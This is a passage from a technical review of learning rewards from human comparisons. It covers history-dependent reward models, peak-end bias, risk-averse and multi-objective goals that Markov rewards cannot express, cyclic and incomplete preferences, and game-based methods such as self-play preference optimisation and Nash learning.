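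Multiple-instance learning is the problem of inferring labels for single items from one label for a whole bag of them. Here the bag is a trajectory, the items are its steps, and the bag's label is the return. Early and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries a list of numbers from step to step, and tried three designs:

- The first predicts the return so far, and takes the change at each step as that step's reward.
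- The second predicts each reward directly and adds them up.
- The third also feeds the current step straight into the reward prediction, so the memory only has to hold information about the past.

In one task, the agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already visited a key zone, but the state contains only the agent's position. A Markov model predicted returns with a mean squared error of 7.76. The third design reduced this to 0.39, and its memory clearly separated situations before and after the agent had the key. The first design predicted returns slightly better (0.36), but its error in predicting single-step rewards was ten times the third design's and about as high as the Markov model's.

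The training data were much richer than human comparisons because a program supplied the exact return of every trajectory. The researchers also limited the hidden state to two numbers because they knew this would be enough. But the third design tolerated wrong labels well. On almost every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before it did as badly as the Markov model with perfect labels.

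### Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, learned from human comparisons, and let some moments count more than others. The score of a clip with H steps is

Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ

where the reward r̂ₜ depends on all steps up to t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. This score replaces the partial return in the Bradley-Terry model. The network computes it in four stages:

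1. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, processes the states and actions. Its output for step t uses only the steps up to t.
2. Another layer turns each output into a reward r̂ₜ and two vectors, a query qₜ and a key kₜ.
3. For each step i, the layer compares qᵢ with the key vectors of all the steps, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the rewards: zᵢ = Σₜ softmaxₜ(qᵢ·kₜ) r̂ₜ.
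4. The clip's score is the average of all the zᵢ. The weight wₜ is therefore the average weight that step t receives.

Since the weights wₜ add up to 1, the score is a weighted average. If a clip has rewards 1, 1, −4 and 1, equal weights give −0.25. If the third step has weight 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the score is −2.5, so the one bad step largely determines it. Equal weights rank clips of the same length in the same order as a plain sum.

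The researchers answered the questions themselves, comparing 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset. They then used the learned reward to train agents on recorded behaviour. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) later tested a similar transformer with answers from about 100 crowd workers who had no experience of reinforcement learning.

The table gives average scores on four datasets in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze (AntMaze), and four in which simpler robots hop or walk. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. All the agents used the same training algorithm.

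| Source of the answers | AntMaze: Markov reward | AntMaze: transformer | Hopping and walking: Markov reward | Hopping and walking: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, Kim and colleagues | 26.3 | 50.0 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Researchers, Kim and colleagues | 20.2 | 49.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Crowd workers, Yuan and colleagues | 51.7 | 51.1 | 89.5 | 74.9 |

The transformer's large lead on AntMaze is weak evidence of how people judge trajectories. It led by 29 points with human answers, and still by 24 points when a program answered by adding up Markov rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest that a reward computed from history is easier for an agent to learn from.

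For hopping and walking, the lead appeared only with human answers, but most of it came from one dataset, where the Markov reward's results varied widely between runs. On the other three datasets, the averages were 79.4 and 83.5. With the crowd workers' answers, the lead disappeared on AntMaze and reversed for hopping and walking. However, with two other training algorithms, Yuan and colleagues found higher averages for the transformer in every group of tasks, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on how the agent learns.

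An experiment with a double backflip is better evidence that history matters. Kim and colleagues taught the move to the Hopper robot with 300 comparisons, while an agent with a Markov reward failed to learn it. The reward for a landing depends on how many times the robot has turned, which can't be determined from its current position and speed.

### Training an agent on such a reward

At each step, the reward model computes a reward from the recent past, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses to train the agent. The agent may also need access to the reward model's memory.

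Early and colleagues add the learned hidden state to the agent's observations, which makes the problem Markov again. Agents that received the true reward without a hidden state did poorly. On two of the five tasks, agents with the best learned model outperformed agents with the true reward and the true hidden state, possibly because the learned hidden state was easier to use.

Kim and colleagues feed the last 100 steps into the reward model and use r̂ₜ as the reward for the latest step, but their agent observes only the current state. They also drop the weights wₜ, so the agent adds up rewards that the preference model averaged with unequal weights. In the four-step example, the clip scored −2.5 with those weights, but the agent would receive an unweighted total of −1.

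They also tried giving the agent the reward predicted for the previous step as a form of history. Its average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze, and from 83.7 to 76.9 on the hopping and walking tasks. They attribute the drop to using settings chosen for Markov tasks. A single past reward may also contain too little information about the history. For example, it might not show whether a robot has a key.

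Newer methods handle the gap between clips and steps differently. *PAWS* (2026) uses whole clips both to learn an advantage function and to update the policy. It did much better than versions that worked step by step, especially with few comparisons. But it gives every step in a clip the same weight, which works less well when a clip mixes good and bad actions. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead tries to find the steps that mattered, using a search to give them more weight. It reports that Preference Transformer's rewards were still far from the true ones in a box-closing task. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses a transformer to summarise the set of preferred trajectories and infers rewards from that summary, without modelling individual comparisons.

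### Peaks and endings

Kim and colleagues partly justify unequal weights with psychological research on how people remember experiences. The best-known finding is Daniel Kahneman and colleagues' peak-end rule. As *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) describes it, people remember how good or bad an episode was as roughly a weighted average of its most intense moment and its end. Researchers have found evidence for the rule in patients' memories of painful medical procedures, in judgements of short but happy lives, and in satisfaction with possessions.

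Suppose one examination causes discomfort of 4 and then 8 in successive minutes, and another causes 4, 8 and then 2. If a patient remembers each examination by the average of its peak and final discomfort, the remembered discomfort is 8 for the first and (8 + 2)/2 = 5 for the second. The patient may then prefer the second, even though it adds an unpleasant minute to the first. A sum of rewards can match this preference only if the extra minute has a positive reward, which would imply that the patient also prefers a minute of mild discomfort to a minute of none.

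Preference Transformer could represent the peak-end rule by putting half the weight on the worst step and half on the last. Weights that depend only on a step's position couldn't represent it, because the worst step can come anywhere in the trajectory.

It is less clear that raters follow the peak-end rule when they compare clips. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that they might, and shows short videos side by side to avoid effects of viewing order, but doesn't measure the peak-end effect. Early and colleagues cite the rule as a motivation, but a program produced their labels. Kim and colleagues used human answers but didn't vary where the peak fell. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) reports a similar bias in how some artificial agents learn values, which isn't evidence about human raters.

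Even if raters follow the rule, it is unclear whether an agent should. The patient might remember the longer examination as better but still want less pain in total, and a robot trained on those memories could learn to prolong discomfort so that it ends mildly. In Early and colleagues' model, the hidden state can represent either a missing key or a bias in memory. Designers would want to keep the first and probably correct the second, but the labels alone don't distinguish them.

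### Caring about bad outcomes

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second averages 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses it, but a cautious person might prefer the first.

Lowering the reward for the bad outcome from 0 to −10 can fix this particular choice, because the gamble then averages only 0.5. But if the person cares only about the worst outcome and would refuse the gamble at any odds, no finite penalty is large enough, as with the doctor who would accept no risk of a patient's death, and adding memory doesn't help. With a reward of −10, the agent accepts the gamble once the chance of winning exceeds 71%, and with −1,000, it accepts above 99.4%.

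Milder risk aversion can fit expected utility and still not be expressible as a sum of Markov rewards. Suppose a person values a trajectory at the square root of its total reward and must choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. At the start, the certain 5 is worth √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble averages ½√11, or about 1.66, so they take the 5. If they have already earned 100, taking the 5 gives √105, or about 10.25, and the gamble averages ½√111 + ½√100, or about 10.27. They now prefer the gamble, so the right choice depends on past rewards.

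Here the state lacks the running total. If we add it, the reward for each step can be the square root of the total after the step minus the square root of the total before it. These rewards add up to the square root of the final total. Haskell notes that earlier work on risk also adds accumulated reward to the state.

Without such memory, when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can turn the return into its square root, its logarithm or any other standard risk-averse utility. This follows from Skalse and Abate's proof that, for these values of γ, if two Markov reward functions rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

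The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including those that can't occur in a given environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that other transformations are possible in tasks where each state can be reached in only one way. They consider this exception unhelpful because the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the reward wouldn't carry over to another one. But the exception normally applies when a language model writes a single answer, because the model's state already contains all the text so far.

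Taking the square root of each total doesn't change their order, so error-free comparisons of trajectories can't show that a person is cautious. Detecting caution requires choices between gambles or policies, as does finding the value of a crash.

### Several aims at once

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for goals that combine several rewards. If some Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as the combined goal, then so does some weighted sum of the separate rewards.

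Maximising a weighted sum of rewards rules out many reasonable goals. Suppose a household robot has three policies, which give Ann and Ben average returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). A designer who wants the worse-off person to do as well as possible prefers the third policy. With positive weights, that policy scores 4 times the sum of the weights. The better of the other two scores 10 times the larger weight, which is at least 5 times the sum, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum never picks the third policy.

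If the designer wants the lower of two people's totals in each run to be high, adding both running totals to the state as memory is enough. Memory can't help if the designer instead wants the lower of their average totals across runs to be high, because that goal violates independence. For example, a coin toss between policies that give the two people (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages 5 for each person, so it beats a policy that gives (4, 4), even though each of the two policies alone loses to (4, 4).

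Apart from a few trivial cases, the theorem also excludes putting one aim strictly before another, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold. It applies to rankings of all policies, not just the choice of the best one. Skalse and Abate argue that the full ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task.

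One proposal is to keep the rewards separate and train the policy directly on the rule that combines them, which works if the rule is smooth enough to have a gradient. Comparisons can supply the separate rewards. Yuan and colleagues asked raters to judge clips of a walking robot separately on speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and how human the movement looked. The trained agent adjusted its speed and height as the researchers changed the targets every 200 steps.

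Other goals concern what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward can express such a goal in any one environment, but that generally no single reward can express it in all environments.

### Aims with different discounts

A weighted sum may still not be an ordinary return if the aims have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with γ = 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with γ = 0.9.

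| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, so they play again. If this continues, they play forever, which is the worst plan in the table. A Markov reward can't express the best plan, because the person has to remember that they have already played.

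Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that each aim, and their combination, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, so that a plan made today remains the preferred plan tomorrow. He also assumes that if every aim is indifferent between two options, so is the combination. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value is then a weighted sum of the separate values. If the weights w₁ and w₂ stay the same and the combination has discount γ, comparing the value before and after a step gives

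w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

Both equations can hold only if γ₁ = γ₂, unless one of the aims has no weight.

The solution is to let the weights change. For each aim, the state stores one extra number, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by γᵢ/γ after every step. With γ = 0.9, the number for work stays at 1, while the number for play falls to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, after the first day. Play is then worth 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28, less than the 0.3 for work, so the person keeps to the plan. When the discounts are constant, the extra numbers depend only on how much time has passed, so storing them takes far less memory than storing a full history.

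The method also gives the first day's preferences control over all later days, which Pitis considers undesirable if people's values change. He proposes gradually pulling the weights back towards current preferences. In his example, the person slowly comes to value an occasional day off. With a pull of 10% per step, the best plan is to play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.2 for playing once and then working forever.

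## What can be done when preferences are cyclic or incomplete?

Adding memory to the state helps only when a person's preferences put trajectories in a consistent order. A cycle violates transitivity, and a pair the person cannot rank violates completeness. No utility function can represent either case exactly, even if it depends on the full history.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

Suppose three people share a household robot that can clean the kitchen in a fast, thorough or quiet way. Their rankings are:

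- Mia: fast, thorough, quiet
- Noah: thorough, quiet, fast
- Omar: quiet, fast, thorough

Each ranking is transitive, but if the three vote on each pair, the results form a Condorcet cycle: fast beats thorough (Mia and Omar), thorough beats quiet (Mia and Noah), and quiet beats fast (Noah and Omar), each by two votes to one.

If three people rank three options as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and an algorithm fits the Bradley-Terry model to their pooled answers, all three options get the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. The model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the true split is always 67 to 33. Its cross-entropy is 0.69, and predicting the true splits would give 0.64, so the problem is hard to detect from the loss. With more people and options, the scores can be equal even when the majorities are larger. If ten people rank ten options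 in the same circular order, each starting one place later, every option beats the next by nine votes to one, and the fitted scores are still all equal.

Small imbalances in how many people hold each preference then decide what the agent does. Suppose 40% of a larger group think like Mia, 30% like Noah and 30% like Omar. Fast now wins 55% of its comparisons on average, thorough 50% and quiet 45%. The fitted model ranks fast first and quiet last, and predicts that 57% of people prefer fast to quiet, when only 40% do. An agent that maximises this reward always cleans fast, although most people prefer quiet to fast.

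Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward function can match every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also model three or more annotators who each rank n answers at random, with better answers more likely to come first. As n grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. The probability that one answer beats all the others falls towards zero, roughly as 1/√n with three annotators.

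These results are less damaging to reward models than they sound. In this random model, the Bradley-Terry formula gives exactly the probability that a new annotator prefers one answer to another. The cycles come from having few annotators for many answers, and they would disappear if the set of answers were fixed, the answers were unequal, and the number of annotators kept growing. But the robot owners' cycle would remain however many people voted, because it comes from groups that want different things.

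### Cycles without disagreement

One person with a perfectly ordinary reward function can also produce a cycle, if the comparison is between policies and chance affects the results. Suppose each of three policies produces one of three returns with equal probability:

- Policy X: 2, 4 or 9
- Policy Y: 1, 6 or 8
- Policy Z: 3, 5 or 7

If the person always prefers the run with the higher return, X beats Y in five of the nine possible pairings, Y beats Z in five, and Z beats X in five. All three policies have an average return of 5, so an agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between them.

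Because such contests can produce cycles, Busa-Fekete and colleagues rank policies by Copeland score, the number of other policies each one beats. This always produces a ranking, and it places every member of the Smith set, the smallest group of policies that each beat everything outside the group, above all other policies. It ties X, Y and Z, because each beats exactly one other policy. A policy's position can also change when the algorithm adds a new candidate.

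### The minimax winner

Another approach keeps the probability of winning for each pair and never converts it into scores. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π\* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers a trajectory from π to one from π′, with ties counted as half. The minimum is over all rival policies π′. If policies can choose at random, a solution always exists and its minimum is exactly one half. Swamy and colleagues call this solution the minimax winner, Wang and colleagues call it the von Neumann winner, and in voting theory it is known as a maximal lottery.

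For the three robot owners, any fixed choice loses to some other option 67% of the time. Choosing each option a third of the time does better, because it wins half the time against any of the three. Against fast, for example, the mixture wins half the time when it also picks fast, a third of the time when it picks thorough, and two thirds of the time when it picks quiet, which averages to one half.

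When three options form a cycle with unequal margins, the minimax winner gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the group with 40% Mias, fast beats thorough by 70 to 30, thorough beats quiet by 70 to 30, and quiet beats fast by 60 to 40. The margins are 40, 40 and 20 points, so fast gets a probability of 40%, quiet 40% and thorough 20%.

The mixture also changes gradually as the makeup of the group changes. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with three types of people. A tiny change in the proportions of each type can switch the best answer under the fitted reward from one option to another, while the minimax probabilities hardly change.

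Random choice preserves minority preferences, as Liu and colleagues say, but only when there is no overall winner. If 51% of people prefer A to B and these are the only answers, the minimax winner always chooses A, just as a reward-maximising agent would. Even in a cycle, Mia gets her favourite kind of cleaning only a third of the time. If the robot can tell who is at home, a separate reward function for each person would serve all three people better.

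Like Busa-Fekete and colleagues' ranking, the minimax winner does not depend on how much better one trajectory is than another, so the risky driving policy beats staying parked however bad a crash is. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) therefore state in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the winner matches the reward-maximising policy if preferences follow a reward function and transitions are deterministic.

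### Self-play

Finding the minimax winner means solving a game between two policies, each of which tries to produce behaviour that people prefer to the other's. Training two opponents together is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one policy is enough. The game is symmetric, so two players that start with the same policy and use the same learning rule would make the same updates. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), works as follows:

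1. Run the starting policy several times and store the trajectories in a queue, usually of 10 to 100.
2. Run the current policy once more to get a new trajectory.
3. Compare the new trajectory with every one in the queue, and use its average result as its reward.
4. Divide this reward equally between the steps of the trajectory.
5. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
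6. Add the new trajectory to the queue, remove the oldest and return to step 2.

Suppose the household robot currently cleans fast 80% of the time and uses each of the other two styles 10% of the time. Given the three owners' preferences, quiet cleaning wins 62% of comparisons with this behaviour, fast cleaning 50% and thorough cleaning 38%. Training therefore makes quiet cleaning more common. Once it is common enough, thorough cleaning wins most often, and later fast cleaning does. The policy can keep cycling through the three styles, so the basic guarantee applies to the average of all the policies during training, not to the last one.

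Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a Markov reward model that they kept updating on new comparisons:

| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| A cycle between three options | SPO's average behaviour almost exactly matched the minimax winner; the reward model ended up choosing one option |
| The trajectory with more true reward always wins | SPO learned as fast as the reward model or faster on most tasks |
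| The same, with some answers reversed at random | SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others |
| High total reward, but with a limit on reward in the last quarter | SPO consistently learned to earn more before the limit applied; the reward model often failed to |

In a further test, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane, and each final position was less preferred than those up to 45 degrees ahead of it around a circle. As training went on, the robot's final position moved around in full circles, as the theory suggests.

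The result with reversed answers is the main reason for caution about using SPO in practice. A reward model averages over many answers about similar behaviour, while SPO computes its reward directly from each batch of comparisons, so mistaken answers affect it more. In the test with a limit on late reward, SPO had an advantage because the experiment included only a Markov reward model. The preferences in that test contain no cycle, and a reward model with memory could represent them.

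A program answered all the comparisons. In the test with error-free answers, SPO used about 1 million comparisons and the reward model about 2.5 million, whereas Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human answers for each robot task. With human raters, SPO would need a learned model to answer most of the comparisons, which Swamy and colleagues did not test.

### Nash learning for language models

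Munos and colleagues train such a model for text. It takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a random person prefers the first. They then train a policy towards the Nash equilibrium of the game between two policies. This equilibrium is the minimax winner, except that the game also penalizes both policies for diverging from a reference model μ.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, solves the problem of a policy that keeps circling. Instead of playing against itself, the current policy plays against a blend of itself and μ:

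π_blend(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ)

π_new(y) ∝ π_blend(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_blend))

Here η is the learning rate and τ is the strength of the drift penalty. Each step blends the policy slightly back towards μ, then makes answers that beat the blend more likely. With a suitable schedule for η, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy, so there is no need to store old copies of a large language model. A smaller penalty weakens the guarantee, and dividing τ by ten multiplies the bound by 100.

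A pairwise model also depends less on which comparisons people make. If the three robot owners compare fast with thorough twice as often as the other pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit raises the score of fast and lowers that of thorough. A pairwise model with enough data predicts 67% for each winner regardless of how often each pair is compared. However, it has more to learn, because 100 answers have only 100 scores but form 4,950 pairs.

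In a text-summarisation test, another language model preferred the best Nash-MD version's summaries to those of a standard reward-trained model 60% of the time. Plain self-play won only 49%. Munos and colleagues warn that the experiment does not show their approach is better, because the two methods used different learned models and they did not tune the settings. The best version also beat every other method in the test, so there was no cycle at the top for a game-based method to resolve.

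Later work has extended the idea. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) has the same target for language models, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) sets up the game for diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the game with one in which the players move in turn, partly because the Nash solution has to choose at random whenever no answer beats all the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents that randomness as reflecting an unresolved disagreement in the group.

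*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests whether pairwise models can learn cycles. Its datasets contain answers rated on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. To create a cycle, the researchers chose three answers and used a different quality to decide each comparison. In one dataset they added a fourth answer that beat the other three. The models first learned to recognise this answer, which raised their accuracy from 50% to 75%. The paper's own model then learned the cycle, but a rival model that described each answer with two numbers never did.

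That order of learning suggests that a cycle matters less for choosing an answer when it doesn't include the best one. An ordinary reward model can also rank the fourth answer first, which is all an agent needs to choose it. Learning the cycle among the other three improves the predictions but doesn't change which answer is best. Because the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria, the experiment shows what the models can represent, not how often people's preferences are cyclic.

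### What it costs to give up rewards

Wang and colleagues ask whether learning from preferences is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. If a reward function lies behind the preferences, their answer is that it need not be. They place an interface between the people and a standard learning algorithm:

1. Record one reference trajectory.
2. Keep a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far.
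3. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, check whether the functions in the set roughly agree on how much better it is than the reference. If they do, return that number without asking anyone.
4. If they don't, ask people to compare the two trajectories many times, convert the share of wins into a difference in reward, and remove the functions that don't fit.

The agent needs no more practice in the environment than it would with known rewards, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the amount of practice. However, the conversion in step 4 requires knowing how reward gaps relate to choice probabilities. If that relationship is nearly flat for large gaps, the number of questions can become enormous, as in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee. The analysis also treats repeated answers about the same pair as independent, but someone who sees the same two clips again may repeat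 their first answer.

As an earlier gamble showed, the best action can depend on which relationship the algorithm assumes. An example from Wang and colleagues shows that comparing every pair of outcomes may not settle the matter. People prefer the best of three outcomes to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80%, and the best to the worst 90.3%. The logistic function explains all three figures with rewards of 0.85, 0 and −1.39, and another curve explains them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst is slightly worse than the middle outcome under the logistic function, but slightly better under the other curve. (The paper prints these two chances the other way round, which makes the gamble worse under both.)

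Without an underlying reward, there is no highest-return policy, so Wang and colleagues aim for the von Neumann winner. Two learners practise in separate copies of the task, and a person compares their results. If the comparison depends only on the final state, such as how clean the kitchen is, each learner can use an existing algorithm designed for rewards that change unpredictably. For a small task with S states, A actions and H steps, the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows roughly as S²AH³/ε².

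This guarantee is still polynomial, but every practice run now needs a new human answer, whereas the interface for reward-based preferences can often infer the reward without one. Wang and colleagues left open whether an ordinary single-agent method could find the winner. Swamy and colleagues' self-play is close to such a method, since only one agent learns, but the agent's reward changes whenever its policy changes.

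### When people can't compare two trajectories

Wirth and colleagues note that preferences with incomparable pairs form only a partial order. Suppose a passenger can't choose between a scenic drive and a fast one. They would prefer a scenic drive that was five minutes shorter to the original, but they still couldn't choose between the shorter scenic drive and the fast one. "Can't choose" therefore doesn't mean "equally good". If it did, both scenic drives would be as good as the fast one, and so as good as each other, but the passenger prefers the shorter one.

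| Treatment of "can't choose" | What the algorithm learns about the three drives |
|---|---|
| Discard the answer | The shorter scenic drive beats the longer one; the position of the fast drive depends on how the reward network generalises |
| Count it as a tie in a Bradley-Terry fit | Shorter scenic 0.76, fast 0, longer scenic −0.76 |
| Learn separate utilities for scenery and speed | The shorter scenic drive beats the longer one; neither beats the fast drive |

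Christiano and colleagues discarded the answer when a rater said that two clips couldn't be compared. This is sensible if the rater couldn't tell what was happening in a clip, because the answer then contains no information about what they want. But if the rater understood both clips and found them incomparable, the reward model still ranks them, even though the rater didn't. Separate buttons for "unclear" and "can't choose" would let an algorithm treat the two cases differently.

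Counting the answer as a tie also adds a preference that the passenger did not report. With just one answer per pair, as in the table, the model predicts that the passenger picks the shorter scenic drive over the fast one 68% of the time. An agent that maximizes this reward would always take the scenic road.

Treating incomparable trajectories as ties does less harm in Busa-Fekete and colleagues' comparisons between policies. Each tie adds half a win to each policy, so it doesn't change which one is ahead. But if 98% of the pairs are incomparable and one policy wins the other 2%, that policy ranks higher on very little evidence.

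Learning several utilities preserves what the passenger said. One trajectory dominates another if it is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one. The algorithm returns all the undominated policies instead of a single best one. This approach requires more detailed answers, such as separate judgements of scenery and speed, and someone still has to choose among the policies. The list also grows with the number of criteria. Among 100 trajectories with random, independent scores, about 5 are undominated on average with two criteria, and about 14 with three.

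### Reasons to keep the return model

The case for giving up rewards depends on how often cycles occur, and there is little evidence on this. Swamy and colleagues and Wang and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments as evidence that individuals can have intransitive preferences. Munos and colleagues call this a long-standing research question. None of the three papers measures how often individual raters have cyclic preferences when they compare trajectories or answers.

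Ordinary mistakes also produce cyclic answers, so counting cycles would not be enough to measure this. Someone who answers at random gives cyclic answers about three items 25% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person whose scores for three items are 2, 1 and 0 does so about 13% of the time, even though their underlying preferences are transitive. A proper test would be to ask the same person about each pair repeatedly and check whether their most frequent answers still form a cycle. For pooled data, engineers could fit a pairwise model and a Bradley-Terry model to the same answers and see which better predicts new ones.

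Until such tests find cycles that affect the best options, the practical reasons for learning a reward still hold. Both a reward function and a pairwise model can evaluate new trajectories without more human answers, but a pairwise model can only compare a trajectory with others, so the result depends on which others are chosen. An agent can also sometimes reuse step rewards in a new task, whereas a policy trained to win comparisons has no step rewards to reuse, so a new task requires solving the game again.
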